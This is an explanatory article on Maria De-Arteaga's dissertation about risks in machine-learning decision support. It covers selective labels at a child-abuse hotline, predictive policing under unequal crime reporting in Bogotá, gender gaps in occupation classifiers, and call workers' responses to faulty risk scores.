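# Maria De-Arteaga's dissertation "Machine Learning in High-Stakes Settings: Risks and Opportunities"

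## The dissertation and the problem of learning from past decisions

*Machine Learning in High-Stakes Settings: Risks and Opportunities* is the doctoral dissertation of Maria De-Arteaga, a Colombian machine learning researcher. She completed it in May 2020 at Carnegie Mellon University for a joint PhD in machine learning and public policy, with Alexandra Chouldechova and Artur Dubrawski as advisers. It studies decision support, in which a model's prediction informs a decision that a person still makes. For example, a judge setting bail may see an estimate of the chance that the defendant will reoffend, and a child-abuse hotline worker may see a risk score for the family named in the call. Such models learn from records of past cases, which earlier judges and hotline workers shaped through their decisions. De-Arteaga asks what goes wrong when these models' predictions inform new decisions,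 and what the experts who make the decisions can add.

The research behind the dissertation appeared as separate papers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, addressed the problem of unobserved outcomes. *Bias in Bios*, on gender bias in classifiers that infer people's occupations from their biographies, appeared in 2019 at the conference now called FAccT. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines hotline workers who received wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed the 2018 idea into a full method. The link between these papers and the dissertation is inferred from their authors, dates and subjects, not from the dissertation's table of contents.

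### From building predictors to studying their risks

De-Arteaga came to machine learning from mathematics and investigative journalism. *Machine Learning for Social Good* (Huber, 2021) describes one of her assignments, about a highway that Brazil had built through the Amazon. She searched hundreds of contracts and spreadsheets for differences between what the contracts promised and what was there. Machine learning looked like a faster way to find such patterns, and she started her doctorate by building tools of that kind. One used EEG recordings of brain activity to predict whether a comatose patient would recover, and another searched for patterns of sexual violence in El Salvador.

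In the Texas McCombs interview *Fighting Bias in Machine Learning*, De-Arteaga said the results were encouraging, but whenever the team considered deploying the tool, it worried that the tool would overburden or underserve some part of the population. In El Salvador, the patterns could have informed policy on sex education. But people who do not report sexual violence often stay silent because they distrust the authorities who collect the data, in many cases with good reason. A policy based on the reports would overlook them, even if the model fitted the data well.

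Because of that worry, De-Arteaga turned to the "risks and opportunities" of the title. In the same interview she describes three strands of work: one on where bias in the data comes from and what a model learns from it, another on the people who receive the predictions, and a third on designing algorithms that lead experts to better and fairer decisions. She told AIhub's *New voices in AI* (2022) that she was excited about AI for the same reason she had been drawn in as a journalist, the chance to find patterns in data and use them, now to assist experts.

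She also told AIhub that her research centers on the gap between what people think an algorithm predicts and what it actually predicts. In hiring, for example, a vendor may present a score as the probability that a candidate will succeed at the job, when the model has only learned which candidates past recruiters would have been most likely to hire. That score is suspect if the recruiters were prejudiced. But data free of harmful societal bias can still mislead, she writes in a research abstract from her doctoral years, on the University of Illinois' *Maria De-Arteaga* page. She gives two technical reasons, omitted payoff bias and selective labels. Both are easier to explain with some notation.

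### What the record holds and what the decision is about

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a child abuse and neglect hotline that receives over 15,000 calls a year. For each one, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a social worker to the home, or to screen it out. This expert decision is D, with D = 1 for a screened-in call. If the call is screened in, the county's records show whether the authorities removed the child from the home within the next 730 days. Removal is the observed outcome, Y, which the county's risk model learns to predict. The call worker, however, wants to know whether the child is at risk. This is the construct of interest, Yc, which no database records.

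De-Arteaga and her co-authors call the mismatch between Y and Yc the construct gap. Suppose a parent has a history of substance abuse, a visit is warranted, and the family can get help without losing the child. Then Yc = 1 but Y = 0, so the model treats the case as a false alarm. If every removed child was at risk, Y has perfect precision (every recorded positive is a true one) but poor recall (it misses many true ones). If some removals are mistakes, its precision falls too.

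A better algorithm would not close this gap, because even a model that predicted removal perfectly would reproduce it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also worry that workers who see these misleading scores every day will gradually adopt the model's criterion. The agency would then investigate mainly the families it is going to separate, neglect children whom a milder intervention could have helped, and come to look like an adversary.

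Omitted payoff bias is one cause of the gap. The term comes from economics, where a payoff is whatever the decision-maker is trying to gain or avoid, and the bias arises when the recorded outcome leaves some of it out. The 2018 paper applies the term to the breadth of the call workers' concerns, since they weigh many harms besides removal. The 2021 paper emphasizes the effect of the decision itself. A home visit may reduce the danger to the child, but a family that was in trouble and recovered after a visit is recorded as Y = 0, just like a family that never needed one. The data therefore cannot distinguish a useful visit from an unnecessary one.

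Error in the labels is called label bias when it also differs between groups or places. The 2021 paper takes its example from work by Obermeyer and colleagues on an American health care program that used predicted medical costs as a proxy for medical need when choosing patients for extra care. Black patients often incur considerably lower costs than equally ill white patients, so an algorithm that predicts cost accurately can rank healthier white patients above sicker Black ones.

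### Selective labels

Y does not exist for every past case, although everything so far assumes it does. If the worker screens the call out, nobody visits, and nobody learns what an investigation would have led to. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. This is the selective labels problem, which Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and others formalised in 2017. Lakkaraju's Stanford thesis, *Human-centric machine learning*, also puts it first among the obstacles to machine learning in law, health care and public policy.

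Let X stand for everything the database holds about a call, and let Y now mean the outcome that would follow if the county investigated. The call worker needs P(Y=1 | X), the probability of that outcome given what the record shows. A model trained on investigated calls estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1), the probability among calls that a worker already thought worth investigating. For calls with features x, the two are related by

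P(Y=1 | x) = P(Y=1 | x, D=1) · P(D=1 | x) + P(Y=1 | x, D=0) · P(D=0 | x).

The data contain no information about P(Y=1 | x, D=0), the probability of the outcome among screened-out calls. A standard statistical correction is to weight each investigated call by 1/P(D=1 | x), so that it also represents similar calls that nobody investigated. The correction requires two assumptions. The first is that X captures everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, so that among calls with the same x, the screened-in ones are typical of the rest. That assumption fails if the worker reacts to, say, something in the caller's voice. The second, called positivity, is that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed, or P(D=1 | x) > 0 for all x.

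Reweighting fails for kinds of call that workers never investigate. In an invented example, workers receive 100 calls of each of three kinds and investigate 80 of the first, 25 of the second and none of the third. Each investigated call of the first kind gets a weight of 100/80 = 1.25, so the 80 calls count as 100. Each of the second kind gets a weight of 4, so the 25 calls also count as 100. The weight for the third kind would be 100/0, which is undefined, and there is no investigated call to apply it to. The model will still score calls of the third kind by extrapolating from the other two, and those scores may be badly wrong. Even if workers had investigated one call of the third kind, reweighting would be unreliable, because one family's outcome would stand for a hundred.

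In 2018, De-Arteaga and colleagues added the argument that positivity will usually fail under selective labels, even when the first assumption holds. In an ordinary sampling problem, such as a survey with a poor response rate, the reason an answer is missing may have little to do with the answer. Under selective labels, the people whose decisions create the gaps are predicting the outcome that goes missing. The surer they are that nothing is wrong in a certain kind of case, the fewer such cases appear in the training data. Sometimes the gaps result from legal rules. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release, so a bail model has little or no chance to learn what happens when such people are released.

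The 2018 evidence is mixed on how much this matters in practice. The researchers had 83,311 hotline referrals from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 variables for each. They trained one model to predict the workers' decisions and another, using only investigated calls, to predict removal. In the real data the two models mostly agreed. The removal model also gave low scores to calls that workers were almost certain to screen out, and there were few such calls. The failure appeared once the researchers altered the data by relabelling every call with a predicted chance of investigation of 0.9 or less as correctly screened out. A removal model trained on the remaining calls did not generalise to the dismissed ones and scored many of them too high. The paper therefore shows a mechanism that could do damage, but not that it had done much at this hotline.

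De-Arteaga's remedy, label amalgamation, is to use the experts' decision as the label where experts nearly always agree. A later paper, *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025), suggests how hard the problem remains where experts agree less. It again studies coma patients, this time people resuscitated after cardiac arrest at one American hospital. Of 2,676 patients, 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support, and no one can know whether any of them would have woken. Biomedical researchers often assume that the withdrawals were right and record these patients as unable to recover. A model trained on such labels can repeat the doctors' mistakes, and if its predictions lead to more withdrawals, the resulting deaths will seem to confirm those predictions.

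The team tried ten ways of filling in the missing labels, some of them based on the judgments of a panel of 38 specialists. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients whose outcome was known. But for 19.6% of the test patients whose outcome was unknown, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%. Testing models against known outcomes, the usual way of choosing between them, therefore cannot show which model to use for the patients for whom the choice matters most. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that designers should look for something else to predict that is knowable and still useful to a doctor, rather than for better ways of filling in the labels.

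### Crime reports in Bogotá

An unreported crime leaves no row in the database, unlike a hotline or hospital case whose outcome is missing. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) studied how unreported crimes affect software used to decide where police patrol. The paper most likely continues the thesis and was not part of it, since De-Arteaga joined the University of Texas at Austin in July 2020, the researchers consulted the survey's web page that October, and the paper appeared in March 2021. De-Arteaga had already raised the same concern in a 2020 column with Maria Cuellar for the Colombian magazine *Semana*.

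Earlier critics of predictive policing had focused on arrest data. They argued that police arrest people where they patrol, and that software trained on those arrests sends them back to the same streets. In reply, PredPol, one of the largest vendors, said that it used no data on arrests or drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, said that their crime data came from victims' reports. De-Arteaga had her own reasons to doubt that this settled the matter, and told AIhub that she had failed "miserably" when she tried to report being robbed to the police.

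Suppose victims in one district report 30% of crimes and victims in another report 15%. If the first district has 1,000 crimes, the police database shows 300. For the second to show 300 as well, it must have 2,000 crimes, twice as many. In the notation used above, Yc is crime, Y is reported crime, and the victim's decision determines what enters the record.

To see what happens when a realistic model is trained on such records, the authors needed reporting rates for areas within a single city, which are rare. They used a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which asks about 10,000 residents across the city's 19 urban districts whether they have been victims of a crime that year and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, depending on the district, and 13% to 33% of victims had gone to the police.

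Since nobody has a map of all the crimes in Bogotá, the authors simulated one. They used a self-exciting point process, a type of model borrowed from the study of earthquakes, in which each event makes further events nearby more likely for a while. The expected rate of crime at location (x, y) and time t is

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tₖ, x − xₖ, y − yₖ),

where μ is a background rate that varies from place to place but not over time, the sum runs over all earlier crimes k, and g is a boost that fades with time and distance. From this process they drew six years of candidate crimes. They thinned the candidates so that each district matched its population and victimisation rate, which gave the "true" crimes, and then thinned those by the district's reporting rate, which gave the crimes known to police. Next they fitted a prediction model of the same family, similar to PredPol's published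 one, to about four years of each dataset. On each of 189 further days the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime as hot spots, about 5.7% of the city. They ran the whole procedure 50 times. Generating the data with almost the same kind of model that they later fitted was deliberate. It gives the software close to its best case, so the errors that remain come mostly from the reporting.

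With all crimes in the data, the model put about the right number of hot spots in every district. With only reported crimes, hot spots moved away from districts where victims stay silent. Usaquén, which has the lowest reporting rate, got on average 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy got 126.1%. The authors also measured how much true crime a square needed, at a minimum, before the model selected it:

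| District | Residents victimised | Victims who reported | Lowest true crime rate that made a hot spot (simulated crimes per square per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

With full data, the threshold was around 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. The absolute figures are low because the simulation used a fortieth of the population to save computing time. With underreporting, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be selected. The reporting rates alone would predict a ratio of about 1.9. The rest of the difference is probably noise, since the measure takes the lowest rate among the selected squares, and Kennedy has many selected squares, which makes an unusually low rate more likely. A much simpler model,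 a weighted moving average of past crime in each square, produced similar distortions, so the choice of algorithm does not seem to be the cause.

De-Arteaga and her coauthors tried to correct for underreporting by dividing reported crimes by each district's reporting rate. The number of hot spots per district came out roughly right, but they were often in the wrong squares. In Usaquén, each reported crime has to stand for nearly eight, so a square where two victims happened to come forward appears to have fifteen crimes, while a similar square where nobody did looks safe. Dividing by a district-wide rate can't correct this difference because it scales every square in the district equally. The simulation also makes the correction easier than it would be in practice, because every square in a district has the same underlying reporting rate. In a real city, the rates would vary from street to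 street, and the police would need a representative survey for each of hundreds of small areas. Existing surveys also record where victims live rather than where the crime took place, which is what matters for patrols.

The study is limited because it is a simulation and leaves out any effect that patrols might have on crime or on people's willingness to report it. The political pattern is also less clear than the El Salvador case might suggest. Usaquén, the district that lost the most hot spots relative to its true number, is among the wealthiest in Bogotá, while the districts that got too many range from middle class to poor. Akpinar and colleagues found no clear link at district level between reporting and socioeconomic advantage, though they expect one in cities where reporting follows wealth more closely. The same mechanism applies elsewhere, since a model trained on reports will send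 police to the wrong places wherever reporting varies enough across a city.

Researchers still find this variation hard to handle. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, applies one reporting probability to every neighbourhood and lists this as a limitation. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) checks crime records for consistency by comparing each area with similar ones. It cautions that a difference between an area's records and those of similar areas does not prove that the area has unrecorded crime.

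## How a classifier of occupations reproduces gender imbalance

A model can treat groups unequally even when its labels are right. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studies classifiers that infer a person's occupation from their online biography. Such a classifier could save recruiters work, because the personal websites where they look for candidates often give no job title in a structured form. The label is the occupation stated in the biography, so it is very reliable. The classifiers still tended to miss women in occupations with few women, and men in occupations with few men.

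### The biographies and the classifiers

The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team searched it for lines that open with two capitalised words, as a name does, followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. They kept 28 frequent occupations, ran the search over sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies. The occupations range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. People usually write such biographies in the third person, so "he" or "she" indicates the subject's gender. The classifier predicts the job title in the first sentence from the sentences that follow it.

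The classifier needs the text in numerical form, called a semantic representation, and the researchers compared three. The first, bag-of-words, records only which words appear. The second averages the text's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. The third uses a recurrent neural network, which processes the embeddings in order, forwards and backwards, and combines the results using "attention weights" that set how much each word counts. The researchers trained each version once on the full text and once on "scrubbed" text, with first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" removed.

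### From a gap in recognition to a larger imbalance

The true positive rate (TPR) of an occupation is the share of its members whom the classifier identifies correctly. For gender g and occupation y,

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(other gender, y),

where Y is the true occupation, Ŷ the predicted one and G the person's gender. The second quantity is the TPR gender gap.

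In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons are women. The bag-of-words classifier, with names and pronouns available, correctly identifies 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Out of 10,000 such surgeons, it would find 6,063 of the 8,540 men and 796 of the 1,460 women, so women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons it found. A recruiter who contacted only those surgeons would reach a group with a smaller share of women than the profession has.

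Bayes' theorem gives the general result. If π is the share of gender g in the occupation, its share among the people whom the classifier correctly identifies is

P(G = g | Y = Ŷ = y) = π · TPR(g, y) / P(Ŷ = y | Y = y).

The denominator is the TPR for the whole occupation, an average of the men's and women's rates weighted by their numbers. If gender g has the lower rate, the average is higher than g's rate, so the fraction TPR(g, y) / P(Ŷ = y | Y = y) is less than 1 and the share of g falls, for any π. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding when π is below one half, because an existing imbalance then grows.

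Since the theorem is only arithmetic, its practical importance depends on whether the gaps really do disadvantage the rarer gender. In these data they generally did. Across the 28 occupations, the TPR gap for women correlated strongly with women's share of the occupation, and scrubbing weakened the correlation only somewhat:

| Semantic representation | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions that change after a gender swap |
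|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

These correlations show how regularly the gaps follow the imbalance, not how large the gaps are. Scrubbing did shrink the gaps, and accuracy stayed roughly the same.

The last column comes from a test of the classifiers that could see names and pronouns. The team removed first names from the test biographies, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and changed nothing else. Among people whom the bag-of-words classifier classified correctly only after the swap, it had originally misclassified 14.7% of the female rappers as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys. The test shows how changing pronouns affects a prediction, but not what the classifier would have predicted if the person had been of the other gender, since that person might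 have had a different career and written about it differently.

Swap tests can mislead when writers usually leave one of the groups unstated. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) found that language models seemed biased against White people in such tests. They suspect that this is because American texts rarely mention that someone is White. This problem should affect pronoun swaps less, because English biographies use gendered pronouns for both men and women.

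De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated repeated use of the recurrent network, with the people it recognised in one round forming the whole pool of candidates for the next. They estimated from the data how the gap changes with a gender's share, and updated the share each round:

next π = π · TPR(g) / [π · TPR(g) + (1 − π) · (TPR(g) − Gap(g))].

(The published formula adds the gap instead of subtracting it, which contradicts the paper's definition and is probably a misprint.) The imbalances grew over ten rounds. If the surgeon rates above stayed fixed, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 4.4% after five rounds and 1.2% after ten. The decline would be much slower in real professions, because they admit new members every year and people also find jobs in other ways.

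### What scrubbing leaves behind

Scrubbing names and pronouns leaves other differences between men's and women's biographies within an occupation, so the gaps can remain. The team trained new classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed text, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that occupation could not help the prediction. The bag-of-words version was correct 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, against 50% by chance. Deleting more words would not be a practical solution, because many words correlate with gender.

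The researchers then found that the network that predicted gender gave the most total attention to the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation network gave "women" more attention when it was trained on scrubbed text. The researchers took this as a sign that the word had become a proxy for gender.

The attention weights are the weakest evidence in the paper. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights in similar recurrent networks agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that shuffling them often barely changed the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention can still be informative, and proposed tests for when it is. The main finding does not depend on this dispute, because the gender guesses and the remaining gaps exist whichever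 words cause them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining gap may arise because men and women in the same occupation specialise in different things, and a biography about an unusual specialty is harder to classify whatever its subject's gender. *Social Norm Bias* (Cheng and Mackey, 2021), a follow-up written with De-Arteaga and Adam Kalai, offers a partial test. The researchers scored how typically feminine the wording of each biography was, then compared women only with other women in the same occupation. In male-dominated occupations, the classifiers tended to give women a higher probability of being in the occupation if their biographies read as more masculine. For word embeddings, the correlation between women's share of an occupation and how strongly the classifier favoured feminine wording was 0.85. A standard fairness correction completely closed the TPR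 gap but left this correlation unchanged, because it sets different cut-offs for men and women without changing how the women rank against each other.

Cheng and Mackey then rebuilt the score from words that do not help identify the occupation, and the correlation fell to 0.60. Subject matter therefore seems to explain part of the pattern, and style much of the rest. With BERT, a language model that interprets each word in its context, the correlation fell from 0.46 to about zero. The new score was less accurate, which may explain some of the decline, but the BERT result is not good evidence that style matters apart from subject.

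### When a gap is an injustice

*Bias in Bios* draws on the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman for its moral objection to the statistical gap. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman defends a general duty not to compound earlier wrongs. Applied to surgeons, the argument is that past discrimination explains why few of them are women, and a classifier that overlooks women worsens the imbalance, so using it compounds an injustice. The biographies cannot establish that past discrimination caused the imbalance, and the paper states its conclusion conditionally. The premise of past discrimination is also easier to defend for women in surgery than for men in nursing, though the theorem applies equally to both.

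Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, later explained when an action compounds an injustice. The person acting must take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for the action, and must extend the harm. In one of her examples, a woman lacks the skills that employers want because her school was unfairly underfunded. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills compounds the injustice, even though its judgment of her is accurate. Hellman considers this a reason not to reject her, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

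The surgeon case fits this account awkwardly. A woman whom the classifier misses is a surgeon with a surgeon's skills, while many of the women whom past discrimination harmed most never entered the profession. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, avoids this difficulty by arguing that inequality along lines such as race and gender causes future harm, however it arose. If employers treat a visible trait as a sign of low skill, people with that trait have less reason to acquire skills, and the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. On this view, compounding the imbalance can be wrong regardless of its origin, though someone must still show that the imbalance does harm.

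In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a group's disadvantage in one respect is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just, and that justice concerns individuals, not group averages. The swap test supports a simpler complaint to which this objection does not apply: two people get different predictions when their biographies differ only in pronouns. But scrubbing removes the pronouns, so the case against the remaining gaps has to rest on the more contested arguments.

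Each of these arguments also depends on someone losing an opportunity, but the classifier predicts what job people hold, not whether to interview them. A surgeon it fails to identify loses an opportunity only if a recruiter relies on its list and does not find her another way. The theorem also covers only correct identifications, while a real list would include people misclassified as surgeons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that sorting people by "he" and "she" leaves out everyone who uses neither. Cheng and Mackey searched for biographies with pronouns such as "they" and "xe", but found more than 20 in only one occupation, professor. Those 21 biographies were too few to support a conclusion.

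### Reducing the gaps without gender labels

Employers often lack data on gender and race, or may not legally use them. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, proposed a correction that uses people's names instead, and only during training. The embedding of a name carries information about gender and race, because it reflects the texts in which the name appears. For each occupation, one version of the method computes

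l = E[(p − mean of p) · (n − mean of n)],

where p is the predicted probability of a person's true occupation and n is the average of the embeddings of their first and last names. This is the covariance between the classifier's confidence and the name. If the classifier is surer about male surgeons than female ones, p rises and falls with the parts of n that distinguish male from female names, and l moves away from zero. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times the average size of l, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A second version sorts names into clusters and penalises differences between them. The finished classifier does not need names at all.

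The team summarised the gaps by their root mean square (RMS) over all categories, which gives large gaps extra weight. On a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, the covariance penalty cut the RMS gender gap from 0.299 to 0.163, while the average true positive rate fell only from 79.5% to 79.0%. That was a favourable test, because the records had no names and the researchers generated names from each person's race and gender. On the biographies, the penalty cut the gap only from 0.173 to 0.165 at best. With over 11,000 words in the vocabulary, the classifier had learned to satisfy the penalty on its training biographies, but the improvement did not carry over to new ones. Scrubbing, which means deleting names and pronouns and also needs no gender labels, was much more effective on the biographies. It lowered the gap to 0.111, and adding a penalty lowered it to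 0.107 at best. Even after scrubbing, one occupation still had a gap of 38 percentage points.

### Tests of newer language models

Modern language models can infer an occupation from a prompt, with no training on labelled biographies. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, gave four open models 270 biographies from each of the 28 occupations, half about women. They hid the original names and pronouns and inserted each of 470 first names in turn. The models did better when the name fitted the stereotype. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between how feminine a name is and the TPR was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. It classed one dietitian as a personal trainer when the name was Duc or Hunter, and as a dietitian when the name was Laquinta or Bonnie. Specialisation cannot explain this, because only the name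 changed. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the much larger ones now in use.

An overall average can hide such gaps. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested a Llama-3.1 model on a reduced version of the dataset. The model correctly classified the occupations of 76.4% of women and 69.2% of men, a difference of 7.2 percentage points, but the RMS gap between women and men across occupations was 28.5 points. Five existing methods for reducing bias left the RMS gap between 25.9 and 30.4 points.

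In simulated hiring, the bias has mostly reversed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked language models whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs, using pairs of profiles identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of twelve models released in 2024 or later, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. The researchers think the reversal comes from changes in the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, though they did not test this.

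Some of these gaps are small enough that how they are measured matters. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit in which ties and a preference for candidates listed in a particular position had effects as large as the demographic ones. The wording of the job advertisement may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which ChatGPT's assessments of candidates reproduced the gendered language of job postings in male-dominated fields.

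Language models can favour women overall and still reproduce old stereotypes. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), language models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up over 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B assigned the job of software engineer to 44% of men but only 10% of women.

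The 2019 finding therefore still has support in the task that De-Arteaga's team studied, at least for small models, but it is no longer safe to assume that a language model used in hiring will disadvantage women. The theorem applies whether a model favours men or women. A model that favoured women equally in every occupation would reduce the imbalance among surgeons and increase it among nurses. Gao and colleagues report averages across many kinds of entry-level job, which cannot show where current models reduce imbalance and where they increase it.

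## What call workers did when the risk score was wrong

A wrong prediction does less damage if the person who receives it can tell that it is wrong. At Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, a software fault gave call workers wrong risk scores on many real calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to study how workers respond to wrong scores, since it would have been unethical to give them false scores on purpose.

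### The screening tool and its fault

Until August 2016, workers decided which calls to investigate using what the caller said and the county's records on the family, which can run to hundreds of items. The county then introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. The first version used one model to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home and another to predict whether someone would report the child to the hotline again. A score of 20 put a child among the riskiest 5% in the developers' test data. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and others, reports that even with the highest score, fewer than half of people are later removed from home.

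The worker saw a single number for the call, the highest score any child in the family received from either model. If a child scored 18 or more on the removal model, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still dismiss the call if a supervisor approved.

The tool looked up the family's data when the call came in, and some of these live queries wrongly returned 0, so a parent with several earlier referrals could appear to have none. Some scores came out too low and others too high. The county told the Associated Press that the problem lasted more than two years, according to the AP investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center as *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). That was most of the time the first version was in use before the county replaced it in December 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019).

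De-Arteaga and her co-authors compared the shown score, which the worker saw, with the assessed score, which the model gives when its inputs are recalculated afterwards. The two were usually equal or close. The researchers excluded calls without a score, calls that the law requires the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, about 19 months before the county began using the tool and 17 months after.

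### What the workers did

Earlier research on decision support had found two opposite failures. Automation bias is following a system's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. A pilot may miss a problem because no alarm sounded, or a doctor may order a needless test because the software suggested it. Algorithm aversion is disregarding a system's recommendations, even useful ones, after seeing the system err. Researchers had mostly observed automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even a good model is often wrong. Call screening is closer to forecasting, but the supervisor rule made it easier to follow the recommendation than to reject it.

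The workers took the tool into account when choosing which calls to investigate. They investigated around 45% of calls both before and after it arrived, probably because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow, but they chose different calls. The share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among calls with an assessed removal score of 18 or more, and fell among calls with low and moderate scores.

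Call workers did not always follow the tool. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among calls with a shown score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose assessed score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. When a call should have carried the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even when the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low. Workers seemed worse at catching scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate calls whose risk was overstated, but only in the highest score range.

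Workers still investigated 57% of the calls that were mistakenly labeled, compared with 45% of calls in general. The label may have led workers to investigate some families they would otherwise have skipped, or these families may have had correct scores just below 18 and seemed worrying anyway. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Investigators never see the score, so their later decisions provide a partial check on the call workers' judgment. When investigators visited families whose displayed score was 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. The workers had therefore picked out families that investigators also thought needed help.

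The share of all investigations that led to services also rose after the county introduced the tool, from 18% to 21%, while the share that staff attached to an already open case rose from 19% to 23%. This is weak evidence that the tool improved decisions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a later comparison by Stanford researchers, who found that the chance of an investigation leading to an open case had fallen by 20%. It also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever their score. Other changes at the agency evidently affect this number at least as much as the tool does.

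After discussing the results with county staff, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova suggest several reasons for them. Workers could still open the original records, which were correct, and find history missing from the score. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed, and workers hired later might not have the same skill. Finally, the tool displayed only a number. If it had also listed the underlying data, workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the originals. These are hypotheses, since the researchers had only past data and could not vary the setup to test which feature mattered.

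### Did they recognise the errors?

The results could mean that workers noticed when a score was wrong, or that they paid little attention to the score and read the records. The assessed score summarises those records, so in the second case their decisions would be closer to it than to the faulty score even if nobody had spotted a mistake.

Later evidence makes this plausible for the middle of the scale. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. The caseworkers paid attention to extremely high or low scores and disregarded those in between. If Allegheny's workers did the same, the difference between 60% and 30% at scores of 11 to 15 shows that they were reading the files rather than overruling scores they had found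 to be wrong.

The rise from 58% to 71% is evidence that workers used the score. But it is hard to reconcile with the finding that the shown score made no difference among high-risk calls. If workers investigated calls with wrongly low scores as often as the others, then seeing a high score cannot have raised the rate. Perhaps there were too few badly misscored calls to measure well how often workers investigated them. Or perhaps workers had learned from using the tool which kinds of history to take seriously, and did so even when the score didn't reflect that history.

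The recalculated scores may also exaggerate the workers' skill, because some inputs changed after the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator. Suppose two families each get a correct score of 12. The worker has the first one investigated, and the visit leads staff to name the mother's partner, who has a criminal record, as the perpetrator. The recalculated score is 17. Nobody visits the second family, so its score stays at 12. In the data, the worker seems to have noticed that the first family's original score was too low, although the worker had no way of knowing about the partner. De-Arteaga and her co-authors think that such changes affected scores less than the false zeros did, but their results combine the two effects.

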